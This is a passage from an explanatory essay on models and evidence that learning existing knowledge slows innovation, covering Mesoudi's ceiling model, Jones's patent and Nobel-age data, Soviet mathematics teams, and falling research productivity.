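| None | 199 |
| Inventing costs half as much | 200 |
| Copying costs half as much | 397 |
| The lifetime budget doubles | 399 |

Better methods of invention get a society to the ceiling sooner but barely raise it, because people at the ceiling spend almost all their effort on copying. Better teaching or a longer working life roughly doubles the ceiling.

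The quality of what people know also depends on whom they copy. People who look across the whole population for the best solution at each step end up with better techniques than people who copy everything the most successful person knows, because they avoid inheriting any poor choices that person may have made. Mesoudi suggests that scientists might have inherited errors from great predecessors, and gives Newton's alchemy as an example. He also found that easier invention can make this worse, because when one person can make several discoveries in a lifetime, later generations are more likely to copy a mixture of good and bad ones.

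Larger groups do better only up to about 100 people, because in a group that size someone usually finds the best of the 100 solutions at each step. If learners copy only the most successful person, the gains stop at around 1,000 people instead. Unlike in Mesoudi's simpler formula, a growing population cannot keep raising the ceiling, because the limit is one person's lifetime.

Mesoudi then let costs fall as knowledge grew. New instruments and methods can make further discoveries easier, and printing and the internet make old knowledge easier to obtain. He started with much higher costs, 100 units to copy a step and 200 to try to invent one. If those costs stayed the same, nobody could get past step 9. But when they fell in proportion to what the population knew, knowledge grew slowly, then very fast, and then stopped growing. This S-shaped curve is like the one the historian of science Derek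 de Solla Price predicted for science in 1963.

Knowledge finally stops growing because Mesoudi added a rule that neither cost can fall below 1 unit. He added it because learning would otherwise become free and knowledge would grow for ever. With a budget of 1,000 units, this minimum puts the ceiling at step 1,000. A minimum of 0.1 would put it at step 10,000. Nothing in the model or in his evidence sets the minimum, so we cannot use the model to work out how close a real society is to its ceiling. Mesoudi hopes that researchers will eventually estimate the costs from data, such as the length of scientific training.

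Learning plausibly always takes some effort, because people take in information slowly and even the clearest explanation takes time to read. But knowledge can keep growing even if learning never becomes effortless. If the effort needed to learn each step halves whenever the number of steps doubles, the total effort stays the same. Continued growth therefore depends on whether teaching can keep improving as fast as knowledge grows.

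### What the ceiling depends on

In the detailed model, every generation must copy every step in the series, including poor solutions that earlier people happened to choose, and nobody goes back to replace them. Real people drop old methods and use many things without learning how others made them. Mesoudi's assumption fits mathematics better than it fits a trade in which a worker can buy a finished part.

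The model also has only one series of steps. Mesoudi acknowledges that real knowledge has many branches, and that new ideas often come from combining them. Suppose that everyone learns the same 50 basic steps and then chooses one of ten specialties. Each specialist can still learn 199 steps, 149 of them in the specialty. Together the population would know 50 + 10 × 149 = 1,540 different steps, nearly eight times as many as with a single series. More specialties would raise the total further.

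Specialisation does not raise the ceiling within a specialty, where knowledge still stops at step 199. It also makes ideas harder to combine. To know two specialties completely, a person would have to learn 50 + 149 + 149 = 348 steps, and nobody has enough effort for that. Two specialists could work together, but Mesoudi's model has no teams. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models people combining techniques from different populations, but it focuses on migration and population growth rather than on how long each person takes to learn.

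The model shows that knowledge reaches a ceiling if a person must learn every step in one series and the effort needed to learn each step cannot fall below some minimum. It is much weaker evidence that technology as a whole will stop advancing. A single field in which every new result depends on all the earlier ones would come closest to meeting the model's conditions.

### Laboratory generations

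Psychologists have tested parts of these models in the laboratory using small "generations", in which one person works on a problem briefly and the next starts from what that person achieved. Derex and Mesoudi list five experiments, by four research groups, in which larger groups did better. In one, people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 watched demonstrations of how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. The tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve in the larger groups.

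An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, flight distance improved over the generations when each person learned from one previous participant, but not when they learned from two or four. People who saw more examples had better planes to copy, but they may have had too much to keep in mind to copy the best one, which would fit the small capacity of working memory. Derex and Mesoudi object that the participants could not choose whom to learn from and had to spend 90 seconds on each example in random order. In Henrich's model, a large group is useful because people can choose to learn from its most skilled member.

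*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) is the best direct test of whether knowledge becomes harder to learn as it accumulates. In the experiment, 570 people built virtual totem poles. They combined items to make simple tools, then used those tools to make better ones. Some worked in chains of four, with 25 minutes each. Each new member received the previous person's recipes but had to make the tools again before using them. Others worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on different days, starting each with their own recipes.

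The people in the chains improved from one generation to the next, as the ratchet predicts. But the time a newcomer needed to remake earlier people's discoveries rose from 20% of the session after one generation to 35%, or 8.7 of the 25 minutes, after three. The people who worked alone needed only 3.2 minutes at the same stage, although they had more tools to remake, and they clearly outscored the chains.

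The people working alone in effect lived through all four generations, so the difference between them and the chains shows what a society loses when a beginner replaces someone with experience. Beginners in the chains had complete recipes that were easy to find, but they did not inherit their predecessors' practice or knowledge of which combinations had failed.

The experiment supports Mesoudi's assumption that learning becomes more demanding as knowledge accumulates, but its participants were nowhere near a ceiling. The fourth person in a chain still had nearly two thirds of the session left for new discoveries. Much of what the researchers measured was the time spent remaking tools. Most people outside the laboratory get their tools ready-made, and Derex and colleagues point out that newcomers who received tools instead of recipes could have started inventing immediately.

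People in larger groups repeated more of each other's work. When two people worked side by side, 45% of the combinations a person tried were new to the group, compared with 34% in groups of four. In the idea production function, an exponent λ below 1 allows for this kind of duplication.

### Growth that does not stop

Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, ask when a society's knowledge can keep growing without limit. They describe the society with two strings of zeros and ones. One string stands for its knowledge, tools and customs, and the other for its needs, problems and goals. The better the strings match, the more resources the society produces. If both strings have length *L* and match to degree *E*, the society produces *L*(2*E* − 1) units. With strings of 100 digits and a match of 80%, it produces 60 units. With a match of 50%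 or less, it produces nothing and starts to use up its reserves.

Each unit of resources allows one attempt to add, remove or change a digit in either string. The society adopts some changes at random and others only if they improve the match. In about 98% of the simulations, the society ran out of resources. The few that grew without stopping needed some random change to avoid settling into a simple, stable state, and enough selection to keep the strings matched. Their growth also sped up, because longer strings produced more resources, which allowed more changes.

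The 98% is an average over many settings, including some in which societies adopt changes almost at random, and the simulated societies start out very simple, so it does not estimate how often real societies fail. The model has no individual learners, so nobody has to catch up. Its societies stop because they spend too much on techniques that do not meet their needs, which could happen even if everyone learned instantly.

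### How much time to spend keeping up

*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which researchers can either discover something new or learn what others have found, a choice that the string model lacks. Knowledge is a single series of steps, as in Mesoudi's model. Each researcher acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time, which could be a month. Discovery takes the researcher one step further, and learning takes them to the level of a colleague who knows more.

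Suppose first that everyone knows who is most advanced. Researchers at the knowledge frontier make discoveries, and everyone else copies them. Just after a discovery, only one person is at the frontier. Each time someone behind the frontier acts, they catch up, until someone at the frontier acts and discovers the next step. With 100 researchers, each discovery takes about 12.5 actions on average. The group performs 100 actions a month, so knowledge advances by about 8 steps a month.

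With 10,000 researchers, it takes about 125 actions to reach the next discovery, and knowledge advances by about 80 steps a month. Speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many make progress only ten times as fast. About 8% of all actions are discoveries in a community of 100, but fewer than 1% are in a community of 10,000, where researchers spend the rest of their time catching up. This corresponds to λ = 0.5 in the idea production function, although here researchers lose time to catching up rather than to duplicating each other's discoveries.

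In the other version of the model, researchers do not know who is ahead or how advanced they are themselves. They spend a fixed share of their actions on discovery and otherwise learn from a randomly chosen colleague, who may know less than they do. Someone who works alone and only makes discoveries advances one step a month. Two people who divide their time in the best way manage about 1.06 steps, and even an unlimited number cannot do better than about 1.44. Larger communities should spend more time learning, but the best share of time for discovery is still 72% in a very large community, compared with about 95% for two researchers.

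Real researchers fall somewhere between the two versions. They know roughly who the leading people in their field are, but they cannot follow everything those people do. The large difference between the versions suggests that it matters a great deal how easily researchers can find the best existing work.

Nunn and colleagues leave out the need for each generation to learn what earlier ones discovered, which Mesoudi's model depends on. In their model, a researcher who is a thousand steps behind can catch up in a single action, just like one who is a single step behind, and nobody retires to be replaced by beginners. Progress therefore never stops, and it does not slow down as knowledge accumulates. Each researcher contributes less only as the community grows, although every discovery is as easy as the one before. Nunn and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a fall in research productivity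 means that ideas have become harder to find.

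## The burden of knowledge: longer training, narrower expertise, larger teams

In Mesoudi's model everyone has to learn every step, so as knowledge grows, learning takes up more of each person's life. Real researchers can choose to study for longer, learn a narrower subject, or work with people who know what they don't. Benjamin Jones used patents to find out which of these choices inventors were making, and built a model of how those choices affect economic growth.

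Jones's example is the microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, which took four people to invent. Ted Hoff, an engineer at Intel, had been using a computer to design circuits and thought it could be the model for a new kind of chip. He worked out the architecture with Stan Mazor and Masatoshi Shima, but Hoff and Mazor did not know how to turn it into a working design or whether it contained mistakes. The project lagged until Federico Faggin took over the design. According to the history that Jones quotes, he was probably the only person in the world who could do it.

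### What inventors did between 1975 and 1999

Jones used a database of the 2.1 million patents the United States granted in those years. It lists inventors by name, so he could follow a person from one patent to the next.

The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, an increase of 35%. It rose in all 36 fields of technology compared, but at different speeds. Patents on organic compounds gained about half an inventor per decade, while patents on clothing and textiles gained less than a tenth of one. Teams grew about twice as fast on American patents as on foreign ones, which had more inventors on average.

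Age was harder to find, because patents do not give dates of birth. Jones wrote a program to look up inventors by name and postcode on AnyBirthday.com, which held the birth dates of 135 million Americans. It found a single match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors whose postcodes he had. Many had probably patented before the data began, so he kept only those who first appeared in 1985 or later, aged 25 to 35. That left 6,541 people. Their average age at first patent was 31.0, and it rose by 0.66 years per decade, with a margin of error of about 0.2 years either way.

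Jones treats the first patent as a sign that training has ended. The gap between one invention and the next was short and did not change over time, so he infers that inventors are older at their first patent because they train longer, not because they invent more slowly. This inference holds only if a beginner's first invention takes about as long as later ones.

Jones accepts that the inventors with known ages are not a random sample. They make up 7.5% of American inventors, and almost all of them entered the sample through a patent whose rights they still owned, because inventors who work for companies usually sign their rights over and those patents do not list postcodes. The website probably took its birth dates from driving licence records, which some states release more freely than others. But when the inventors in the sample patented again, they signed over their rights nearly as often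 as American inventors in general, and the upward trend in age remained when Jones adjusted for ownership, field and team size.

Another problem is that the age limits exclude anyone who first patented at 36. If more people were starting that late, the true rise was probably larger than the measured one. However, Jones found no upward trend among people who first patented at 35 or older. The rise appears in 29 of the 36 fields, but it is statistically significant in only 12 because the samples are small.

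Nobel prizes provide a separate check over a much longer period. Jones found that the age at which winners did their prize-winning work rose by 5.8 years per century, or 0.58 per decade, which is close to the figure for inventors. The age at which they finished their highest degree rose by 4.1 years per century. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) reports a much steeper change among American medical researchers. The share of lead researchers on federal health grants who were 36 or younger fell from close to 18% in 1980 to about 3% in 2010. This is weaker evidence about learning because the share also depends on how the funding agency chooses among applicants.

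In *The Age of Invention*, Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman have since matched 1,508,676 inventor ages to patents granted between 1976 and 2018. With a sample that large, researchers could check whether the trend holds for inventors who sign over their patent rights and whether it continued after 1999.

### Measuring specialisation

Jones estimated how specialized inventors were by measuring how often an inventor's next patent fell into a different one of the patent office's 414 classes. Patents don't record how much their inventors know about other subjects, but someone who knows several fields should change class more often than a specialist. He counted only people who invented alone, because a team member can appear to change field when a teammate supplied the new expertise.

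These inventors changed class about 54% of the time. The share fell by about 3.4 percentage points per decade, or 6% of its average level. It fell in 34 of the 36 fields, and the percentage decline was about the same when he sorted patents into 36 broader categories or only six.

The end of the data in 1999 could have produced a false trend. Someone who patented in 1975 had 24 years to patent again, but someone who patented in 1996 had only three. People who take longer between patents are more likely to change fields, so the shorter wait alone would have made later inventors look more specialised. To prevent this, Jones used only pairs of patents in which the second application came within three years of the first and the patent office granted each patent within three years of its application. This restriction limits the result to the years 1975 to 1993 and to people who patent often. Without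 it, the fall looks like 9% per decade.

The 6% is a fall in how often frequent solo inventors change class, and their knowledge may have narrowed by more or less than that. An inventor may also stay in a field because it is doing well. As teams became more common, the remaining solo inventors may have become less typical of inventors as a whole, which could raise or lower the figure.

### Deeper fields have larger teams but not older beginners

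At any given time, inventors in some fields have more to learn than those in others. Jones roughly measured the knowledge behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. These counts grew quickly over time, so he compared each patent only with others from the same year.

Patents with larger trees had more inventors. He estimates that a tree one standard deviation above average goes with about 0.15 more inventors than an average tree, and that moving from two standard deviations above to three adds about 0.4. He also writes of a whole extra person for the deepest patents, which is more than these estimates imply. Large teams cited slightly fewer patents than small teams did, so the pattern does not come from larger teams citing more. Solo inventors in deeper areas were also less likely to change class, but only by one or two percentage points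 for each standard deviation.

Age at first patent hardly varied between fields. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors and patents on amusement devices had 1.41, but the average inventor in each field first patented between the ages of 29 and 30. These averages could not have differed much, because they include only people who first patented between 23 and 33. But Jones found similarly small differences with other age ranges, and a citation tree one standard deviation larger was associated with a first patent at most 0.1 years later.

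The simplest version of the argument does not easily explain this. If inventors start later because there is more to learn, people who invent drugs should start later than people who invent toys.

### A model of what to learn

In the model, this results from two choices, which field to enter and how much of it to learn. Everyone chooses a career at birth, picking whichever pays more over a lifetime. Production workers need no training and earn a wage. Innovators pay for an education and then earn royalties from their ideas.

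Each area of application, such as aircraft or drugs, rests on several kinds of basic knowledge. For aircraft, these include fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. Jones arranges them around a circle with a circumference of 1. An innovator picks a starting point and learns an arc of length *b*, the breadth of their expertise. Someone with *b* = 0.25 knows a quarter of the circle. The depth *D* is the amount there is to know at each point, so the innovator learns *b* × *D* in total.

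Depth differs between fields and changes as technology advances:

D = D̂ · X^δ

*X* is the economy's productivity, or output per production worker, and D̂ is a constant for each field. The exponent δ (delta) sets how fast knowledge deepens as productivity grows. If δ is 1, doubling productivity doubles the amount to learn at each point.

**The cost of education.** Learning more costs more:

E = (b · D)^ε

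With ε (epsilon) equal to 2, someone who learns twice as much pays four times as much.

**The flow of ideas.** Each innovator has new ideas at a rate of:

Â · X^χ · L^(−σ) · b^β

Â is the richness of the field. The exponent χ (chi) is the effect of existing technology on the search for new ideas, leaving aside what people have to learn. *L* is the number of innovators at the same point in the field, and σ (sigma) measures how much they hinder each other by having the same ideas. The exponent β measures how much breadth of knowledge helps, because someone who knows more can combine more. This β is unrelated to the one in Henrich's formula.

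Suppose that learning 1% more breadth raises an innovator's income from ideas by 0.6% (β = 0.6) and the cost of education by 2% (ε = 2). The innovator gains from learning more until the extra income equals the extra cost, which happens when education costs 30% of lifetime income from ideas. This share is β/ε regardless of the field's depth. Each unit of breadth costs more in a deeper field, so innovators there learn less breadth and spend the same share of their income from ideas on education.

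If one field paid better than another, new innovators would enter it until crowding made incomes equal again. Innovators in every field therefore earn the same. They also spend the same share of their income on education, and so the same amount. If one field is twice as deep as another, its innovators are just as educated, but their expertise is half as broad.

Crowding can strongly affect which fields people choose. Suppose σ = 0.2 and two fields offer equally good opportunities, but one is twice as deep. Innovators in the deeper field have expertise half as broad, so each has about a third fewer ideas. They earn as much as innovators in the other field only if they have an eighth as many competitors. Real fields also differ in their opportunities, which is why drug research can be both deep and crowded.

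Turning an idea into a product requires knowledge of the whole circle. If each innovator knows a fraction *b* of it, the team needs 1/*b* people, rounded up, so innovators who each know a quarter need a team of four. Teams are larger in deeper fields because each innovator there knows less of the circle.

Jones's model matches the patent data, in which inventors in deeper fields work in larger teams, specialize more narrowly, and start at the same age as inventors in other fields. But his 2004 draft contained both the model and the data, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about data he had not yet seen.

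### Why expertise narrows over time

Innovators' incomes grow as fast as productivity, and they spend a fixed share of their income on education, so their education spending grows just as fast. Expertise gets broader if this spending grows faster than the depth of knowledge, and narrower if it grows more slowly.

Take δ = 1, ε = 2 and growth of 2% a year. In about seventy years:

1. Productivity quadruples, and so does the depth of every field.
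2. Innovators spend four times as much on education. Since cost rises with the square of what they learn, they learn twice as much.
3. They know twice as much in a field that is four times as deep, so they cover half as much of the circle.
4. Teams are twice as large.

In general, breadth changes at (1/ε − δ) times the growth rate of productivity. If δ is greater than 1/ε, each generation studies more and covers less of its field. If δ is less than 1/ε, knowledge deepens slowly enough that innovators cover more of their field.

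In this model, the burden of knowledge is growing if expertise narrows and teams grow while training lengthens. Longer training alone is not enough evidence, because innovators buy more education as they get richer, even if knowledge never gets deeper. Jones likewise says of the data that if there were no more to learn, people who studied for longer should know about more subjects, not fewer. The argument therefore depends heavily on the measure of specialisation, which is the least direct of the three. Team size supports it, but teams could also have grown because travel and communication became cheaper or because laboratories became more generous in naming people as inventors.

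### Deriving the growth rate

Each year's gain in productivity is the number of innovators times the average amount that each adds. If the growth rate *g* is steady, the total gain must grow at the same rate as productivity. The total gain grows for four reasons:

- The number of innovators grows at the same rate as the population, g_L.
- Existing technology changes the productivity of each innovator at a rate of χg.
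- Crowding lowers it at a rate of σg_L.
- Changing breadth alters it at a rate of β(1/ε − δ)g, which is negative when expertise narrows.

Adding these up gives:

g = g_L + χg − σg_L − β(δ − 1/ε)g

Collecting the terms with *g* on one side gives the growth rate:

**g = (1 − σ) g_L / [1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε)]**

The term β(δ − 1/ε) is the burden of knowledge. It is large if knowledge deepens quickly or if narrow expertise greatly reduces a person's ability to have ideas. It is zero if education grows just fast enough to keep the breadth of expertise the same.

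If the population grows by 2% a year, with σ = 0.2 and χ = 0.5, growth without the burden is 0.8 × 2% / 0.5 = 3.2% a year. With β = 0.6, δ = 1 and ε = 2, the burden term is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which raises the divisor from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers growth to 1.6% / 0.8 = 2.0%. These values are illustrative, since Jones does not estimate the parameters.

Over seventy years, productivity would rise about ninefold without the burden and fourfold with it. With the burden, narrower expertise cuts each innovator's number of ideas by a third, existing technology doubles it, and crowding reduces it by a quarter. These effects cancel out, so each innovator adds as much to productivity as one did seventy years earlier. Productivity is by then four times as high, so that addition is only a quarter as large in percentage terms. Growth stays at 2% because there are four times as many innovators.

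The table shows how growth changes with different assumptions, with σ = 0.2 throughout:

| Population growth | χ | Burden term | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 0 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0% |
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0% |

### Why the burden does not stop progress

Making the burden term ten times as large cuts growth from 2.0% to 0.5%. The term is in the denominator, so no finite value can stop growth while the population is growing.

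Knowledge reaches a ceiling in Mesoudi's model because everyone must learn every earlier step. In Jones's model, innovators can always learn a smaller part of existing knowledge, so training takes a constant share of their income.

The age data do not suggest that training is close to taking up a whole career either. If an inventor starts at 31 and stops at 65, a delay of 0.66 years per decade shortens the career by about 2% per decade and would take about 500 years to eliminate it. A 14-year trend is too short to extrapolate that far, but training would have to lengthen much faster to stop invention within a few generations.

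The model avoids a ceiling partly because it assumes that teams form instantly and members help for free. An innovator who knows a thousandth of the circle needs a thousand people to carry out an idea. Jones notes that if teams were costly to assemble, innovators would prefer broader expertise to large teams. They would then need more education, and the burden would probably slow growth more than his equation suggests. If the cost per person kept rising with team size, a case the model does not cover, further narrowing might eventually become pointless and would no longer prevent a ceiling.

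Teams may also have an advantage that Jones's model omits. In the model, teammates only help to carry out an idea that one person has already had. If people with different training also have better ideas together, teamwork makes up for some of the loss from narrower expertise. *Expertise diversity of teams predicts originality and long-term impact* (2022) covers more than 11 million research papers published between 1970 and 2019 and finds that teams whose members had more varied earlier careers tend to produce more original work with more lasting influence. This is a correlation, however, and good researchers may simply find it easier to attract colleagues from other fields.

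### Why growth needs more and more researchers

As in the idea production function, growth in this model falls towards zero if the population stops growing, with or without the burden. Jones concluded in his 2004 draft that if innovation is getting harder and the world cannot keep increasing its research effort, productivity growth "will slow and, ultimately, cease". Productivity itself would still rise, but by a shrinking percentage.

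As in Kremer's model, a growing population supplies more innovators, but in this model it also gives each idea more users. The additional users raise royalties, which makes a longer education worthwhile. The model fits the twentieth century, when research effort grew but productivity growth did not speed up, and patents per research worker fell.

### Why growth data cannot identify the burden

The second and fourth rows of the table both have growth of 2.0%. In one, existing technology helps a good deal (χ = 0.5) and the burden takes away 0.3. In the other, existing technology helps less (χ = 0.2) and there is no burden. An economist who saw only population and productivity growth could not tell the two economies apart.

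The growth rate depends only on the difference between χ and the burden term. In the idea production function, that difference is the exponent φ, and 1 − σ is the exponent λ. Charles Jones's estimate of φ = −2 for the United States could therefore mean that χ is −2, because the easy ideas have gone, and the burden term is 0. It could also mean that χ is 0.5 and the burden term is 2.5, or any other pair of numbers with the same difference.

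Benjamin Jones accepts this, and he also accepts that each of his facts about inventors could have another explanation. He argues that the burden of knowledge is the simplest explanation for all of them together.

*against the burden of knowledge*, a forum post by a critic of the hypothesis, compares research to a car that is burning more fuel, perhaps because it is going uphill, the road is rough, or the engine is wearing out. Its author admits that an earlier post showed only that something was getting harder, not what. Poorly run research institutions would lower growth just as a heavier burden of knowledge would, so separating these causes takes evidence from individual researchers, fields or events.

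### What could lighten the burden

Jones describes some ways growth could continue without ever more researchers. New technologies could open opportunities so quickly that each innovator's output keeps rising despite longer training, or a scientific revolution could simplify what people need to know. In the 2004 draft, Jones allows δ to be negative because new ideas may replace old ones and leave less to learn.

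Better teaching could help too, but a single improvement would speed up growth only for a while, as in the idea production function. Teaching would have to keep improving to raise growth permanently. Jones thinks continued improvements could in principle outpace the growth of knowledge, but that there is probably a physiological limit to how fast people can learn.

His model also puts all learning at the start of life, whereas in Nunn and colleagues' model, researchers keep interrupting their work to learn what others have just found. Working scientists learn both early on and throughout their careers. Age at first patent does not reflect the time they spend keeping up with their field after training, so the patent data could understate how much of a career goes to learning.

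## How much of the slowdown in innovation is due to learning

Economists cannot tell from an economy's growth rate why innovation is getting harder, so they have looked for the effects of learning in the careers of individual scientists. Famous scientists are the easiest to trace, because biographers record when they were born, earned their degrees and did the work that made them famous.

### Great inventors and Nobel laureates

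In *Age and Great Invention*, Benjamin Jones (2008) compared Nobel laureates with 286 great inventors listed in two almanacs of technology. Over the twentieth century, the laureates' age at their prize-winning work rose by about six years, and the inventors' average age rose by about five. The almanacs are a useful check because they only list each year's important inventions, while a prize committee might gradually come to favour lifetime achievement, which would make laureates look older. Among people in the same field and born in the same country, the rise is about eight years in both groups.

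Part of this rise comes from an aging population rather than from learning. If a country has more 50-year-old researchers and fewer 25-year-olds, more of its discoveries will come from 50-year-olds, even if people of each age are as inventive as before. Jones removed this effect using American census data on the number of people of each age in each year. With these data, he estimated how inventive each age group must have been to produce the ages he observed among 294 American-born achievers.

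Jones found that great innovators became active at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, with a margin of error of roughly six years either way on the change. The age of peak ability moved from about 30 to nearly 40. Inventiveness in later life did not change, so the later start shortened innovators' careers. He attributes five years of the eight-year rise in average age to this later start and three to an ageing population.

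Laureates' age at their highest degree rose by four years, so longer formal education could explain half of the estimated delay in their start. Some of the rest may come from training after the doctorate. Jones also used the world wars to test whether people can skip training. Laureates who were between their first and last degrees when a war broke out finished about two years later than others. Those interrupted by the Second World War also did their great work two to three years later. The First World War had no such effect, but it interrupted the training of only ten laureates. These delays show that scientists had to make up lost training, but not that they needed more training over time.

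Jones considers other reasons why people might study longer or make great discoveries later. People who expect to live longer have more years to use an education, but a ten-year-old American boy in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few people make great discoveries after that age. Scientists might also need longer to build the reputation that wins large grants, but economists rarely need large grants, and their age at great achievement also rose substantially.

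### Physics, where the trend reversed

Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, looked at 525 laureates in three sciences separately. Their average ages at the time of the prize-winning work were:

| Field | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 | Rise in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

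These rises are larger than the six years above because they compare the two ends of the period, where there are few laureates. The margin of error for physics is about seven years either way.

The share of physics laureates who did their prize-winning work before they turned 40 was 60% before 1905, reached 78% in the mid-1930s and then fell to 19% by 2000. The young physicists of the 1920s and 1930s were working out quantum mechanics, which replaced much of the older theory of matter and light. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew little classical electromagnetism, and two years later he produced the first full version of quantum mechanics.

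Several other measures moved in the same direction at about the same time. More of the prize-winning physics was theoretical, and laureates took their doctorates younger. The most-cited physics papers also referred to unusually recent work, which suggests that physicists needed less of the older literature. Individual physicists' papers show a similar citation pattern over their careers, so the arrival of new people in the field was not the only cause.

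This is good evidence that people start earlier when there is less to learn, but a new theory also opens up easy discoveries, which could explain the same pattern. Theorists made their great discoveries 4.4 years younger than experimenters on average, so some of the change reflects the kind of work physicists were doing, although the pattern also appears within each group. Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have found the cause. They also found that finishing the highest degree a year later is associated with doing great work only 0.3 years later, so a four-year rise in the age at the degree would account for just over one year of the rise in the age at achievement.

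### When Soviet mathematics reached the West

*Science as a map of unfamiliar terrain*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, explains that an ideal test would add a large amount of knowledge to some fields and none to others. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to doing this. Soviet mathematicians had needed permission to travel or publish abroad, and few foreigners read Russian, but after 1990 Soviet results spread quickly. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had asked everyone in America who might help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. A Soviet colleague told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

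Soviet mathematicians were strong in some subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, and much weaker in others, such as commutative algebra. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, compared the three subfields where Soviets had contributed most with the three where they had contributed least. They used 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010 and left out every paper with a Soviet author, so that teams could not grow merely because Soviet mathematicians had joined them.

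Average team size rose from 1.34 authors before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards in the Soviet-rich subfields, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the Soviet-poor ones. After adjusting for subfield and year, Agrawal and colleagues estimate that teams grew 8% more where the new knowledge had arrived. The gap between the two groups had been stable for two decades before it began to widen in 1990, and the widening became statistically clear after about eight years.

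Mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields also specialised more, and the number of topics on which they published fell by 7% relative to mathematicians in Soviet-poor subfields. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the same people before and after 1990, the relative fall was only 1%, so most of the narrowing came from a change in who was publishing. In Soviet-rich subfields, mathematicians five years into their careers covered 6% fewer topics than their predecessors had, relative to the change among beginners in Soviet-poor subfields. This fits the burden of knowledge, because researchers must choose how much to learn at the start of their careers.

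Another possible cause is competition. Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated to America and Europe after 1990, and people who face more rivals for jobs may work together to share the risk. Few of the emigrants went to Japan, so Agrawal and colleagues looked at Japanese journals and found that teams there grew by about 7% more in the Soviet-rich subfields. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), adds that the effect outside the United States does not depend on how many Soviet scholars lived in each country.

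The estimate falls to about 5% when Agrawal and colleagues compare the three most Soviet-rich subfields with all the others, and it is not statistically significant when they rank all 33 subfields by Soviet strength. They warn that researchers may absorb a gradual increase in knowledge more easily than a sudden one.

They roughly calculate that new knowledge accounts for 24% of the growth in team size in the Soviet-rich subfields, or 8% out of a total rise of 33%. The Soviet results gave mathematicians more to learn and also more to build on, so they may have found more theorems as well as working in larger teams. This is the best causal evidence that the burden of knowledge exists, but it measures the effect on team size, not how much the burden slows innovation.

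### Falling research productivity

The usual measure of the slowdown comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. The Jones here is Charles Jones. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the number of researchers doubles and growth stays the same, research productivity has halved. To count researchers across the American economy, Bloom and colleagues divided spending on research and other intellectual products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This effective number of researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while productivity growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year, halving about every 13.6 years.

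They found similar falls in narrower areas:

| Area | Fall in research productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 6.8 |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5 |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5 |
| American firms, on average | about 10 |

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

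Economists dispute whether figures for the whole economy are misleading. Suppose an economy has ten times as many researchers as before, but also makes ten times as many products. Each product then has the same number of researchers as before and can improve at the same rate, yet research productivity for the economy appears to have fallen by nine tenths. To answer this objection, Bloom and colleagues studied chips, crops and diseases separately, and found that research productivity fell in each. They concede that these cases may not be typical. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the firms they sampled, but they say those data are of lower quality. They also suggest that research productivity in chips fell so fast partly because research effort rose so fast.

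Another dispute is over the benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, questions the assumption that a fixed number of researchers should produce a constant percentage of growth. This matters for the role of learning because research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, would fall as the economy grew even if each researcher added as much output as before.

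Benjamin Jones measured the absolute gain in income per researcher rather than the percentage gain. The United States had about 19 times as many knowledge-producing workers in 2000 as in 1900, and income per person was about six times as high. At a steady growth rate, the yearly gain in income was also about six times as large, so the average knowledge-producing worker contributed 6/19, or 32%, as much as in 1900. Measured by percentage growth, the figure is 1/19, or about 5%. The percentage measure shows how many more researchers a country needs to keep growth constant, but the absolute measure is a better guide to whether researchers themselves have become less effective.

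### How large is the brake?

The effects of learning can be compared with both measures. The comparison below is an illustration, not an estimate, because it combines figures for different periods and groups of people.

Suppose inventors start at 29 and stop at 65, and the starting age rises by 0.66 years a decade, as in the patent data. After a century they start at 35.6. Their careers shrink from 36 years to 29.4, a fall of 18%, or 0.2% a year. Research productivity falls by 5.1% a year, so shorter careers explain about 4% of the slowdown.

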